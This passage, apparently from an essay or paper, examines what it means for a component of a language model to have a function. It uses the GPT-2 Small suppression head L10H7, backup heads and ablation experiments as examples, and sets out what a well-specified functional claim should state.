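| Goal contribution | Suppression contributes to a state that the whole tends to bring about | Tests of whether the whole reaches that state from different starting points |
| A goal of the head's own | The head finds another way to the same result when conditions change | A test that reverses the effect of its signal |

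The evidence from McDougall and colleagues fits the first row. It strongly supports the claim that the head has a function relative to the prediction of ordinary text. The head has no such function relative to the capacity to choose "Mary", because it makes that correct choice less likely.

There is hardly any evidence for the second row. McDougall and colleagues say they don't know why language models form such heads. They found the same behaviour in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches parts off at random during training, so dropout cannot be the whole reason. A researcher could save copies of a model throughout its training, then train another on text in which a predicted repeat is always correct. If the head forms because suppression lowers the training loss, the second model should not develop such a head. Even that result would not satisfy Garson, who requires selection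 among rivals, though on Millikan's account the head could derive a function from its training.

The remaining accounts offer little support for saying that the head has a function. GPT-2 Small's weights do not change while it runs, and people store and copy them, so the head and the network do nothing to maintain each other. A model that outputs probabilities for the next word and stops does not obviously tend towards any state, although an agent built around such a model might. The head also has no target of its own by the test used for neurons, because if an experimenter reversed the sign of its signal, its fixed weights would keep responding to the same predictions and it would raise the scores it used to lower.

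Calling a component a representation still requires choosing an account of function. Williams and colleagues define a representation as an internal component whose *function* is to encode something outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. On that definition, saying that a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge makes a claim about the feature's function, and showing that the feature is active when the bridge comes up is not enough to support that claim.

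### What a claim about a part should state

Despite these failures, experiments on parts can establish functions in a trained network. Jonas and Kording had complete access to their simulated chip, but they removed only one transistor at a time and tested only three games. Researchers with the same access to a network can also read the weights that connect a part to everything that receives its signal, repeat an experiment on many kinds of input, and remove parts in combination. In the Mary and John task, for example, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and then held the supposed backups at the activity they had in the intact model. The gap between the two names shrank sharply, which is good evidence that changes in the backups' activity produce the repair.

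What such evidence supports depends on the conditions of the experiment. Let $G(x)$ measure how well the whole network does on an input $x$, let $p$ be the mix of inputs, and let $G_{-i}(x)$ be the result after the researcher replaces part $i$'s signal. The average effect of the part is

$$\Delta_i=\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\bigl[G(x)-G_{-i}(x)\bigr].$$

A part's value depends on $G$, $p$ and $G_{-i}$. One transistor was essential under one choice of $G$ and irrelevant under another, because disabling it stopped one game but not the other. The swimmer's sensor looked useless when a different $p$ put it in calm water. $G_{-i}$ depends on the other parts as well as the replacement signal, and backup heads can hide the effect of removing the heads they replace. A claim that a part has a function should therefore state which capacity of the whole that function explains and which inputs researchers used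 to test it.

A claim about a component's function should also name the parts that read its signal, since the same spike can help or harm a *Paramecium* depending on how its cilia respond. $\Delta_i$ depends on both the part's signal and how other parts use it, so a large value doesn't show what each contributes. For L10H7, a reasonably complete claim would be that on ordinary web text the head helps GPT-2 Small predict the next word by lowering the scores of words that earlier layers predict and that have already appeared, mostly through its direct effect on the output. Someone who tried the head on computer code or another language would then know which part of the claim they were testing.

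A researcher who knows what a part does should also be able to predict the effect of a change that nobody has tried. Bushnaq and colleagues made such a change to a piece of their model that helps complete emoticons. They rewrote what the piece adds to the network so that it would favour the letter "o", and the model became more likely to produce an "o" after a colon, as they had intended. But they had deliberately picked a behaviour that seemed to depend on few pieces, and ordinary retraining on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.
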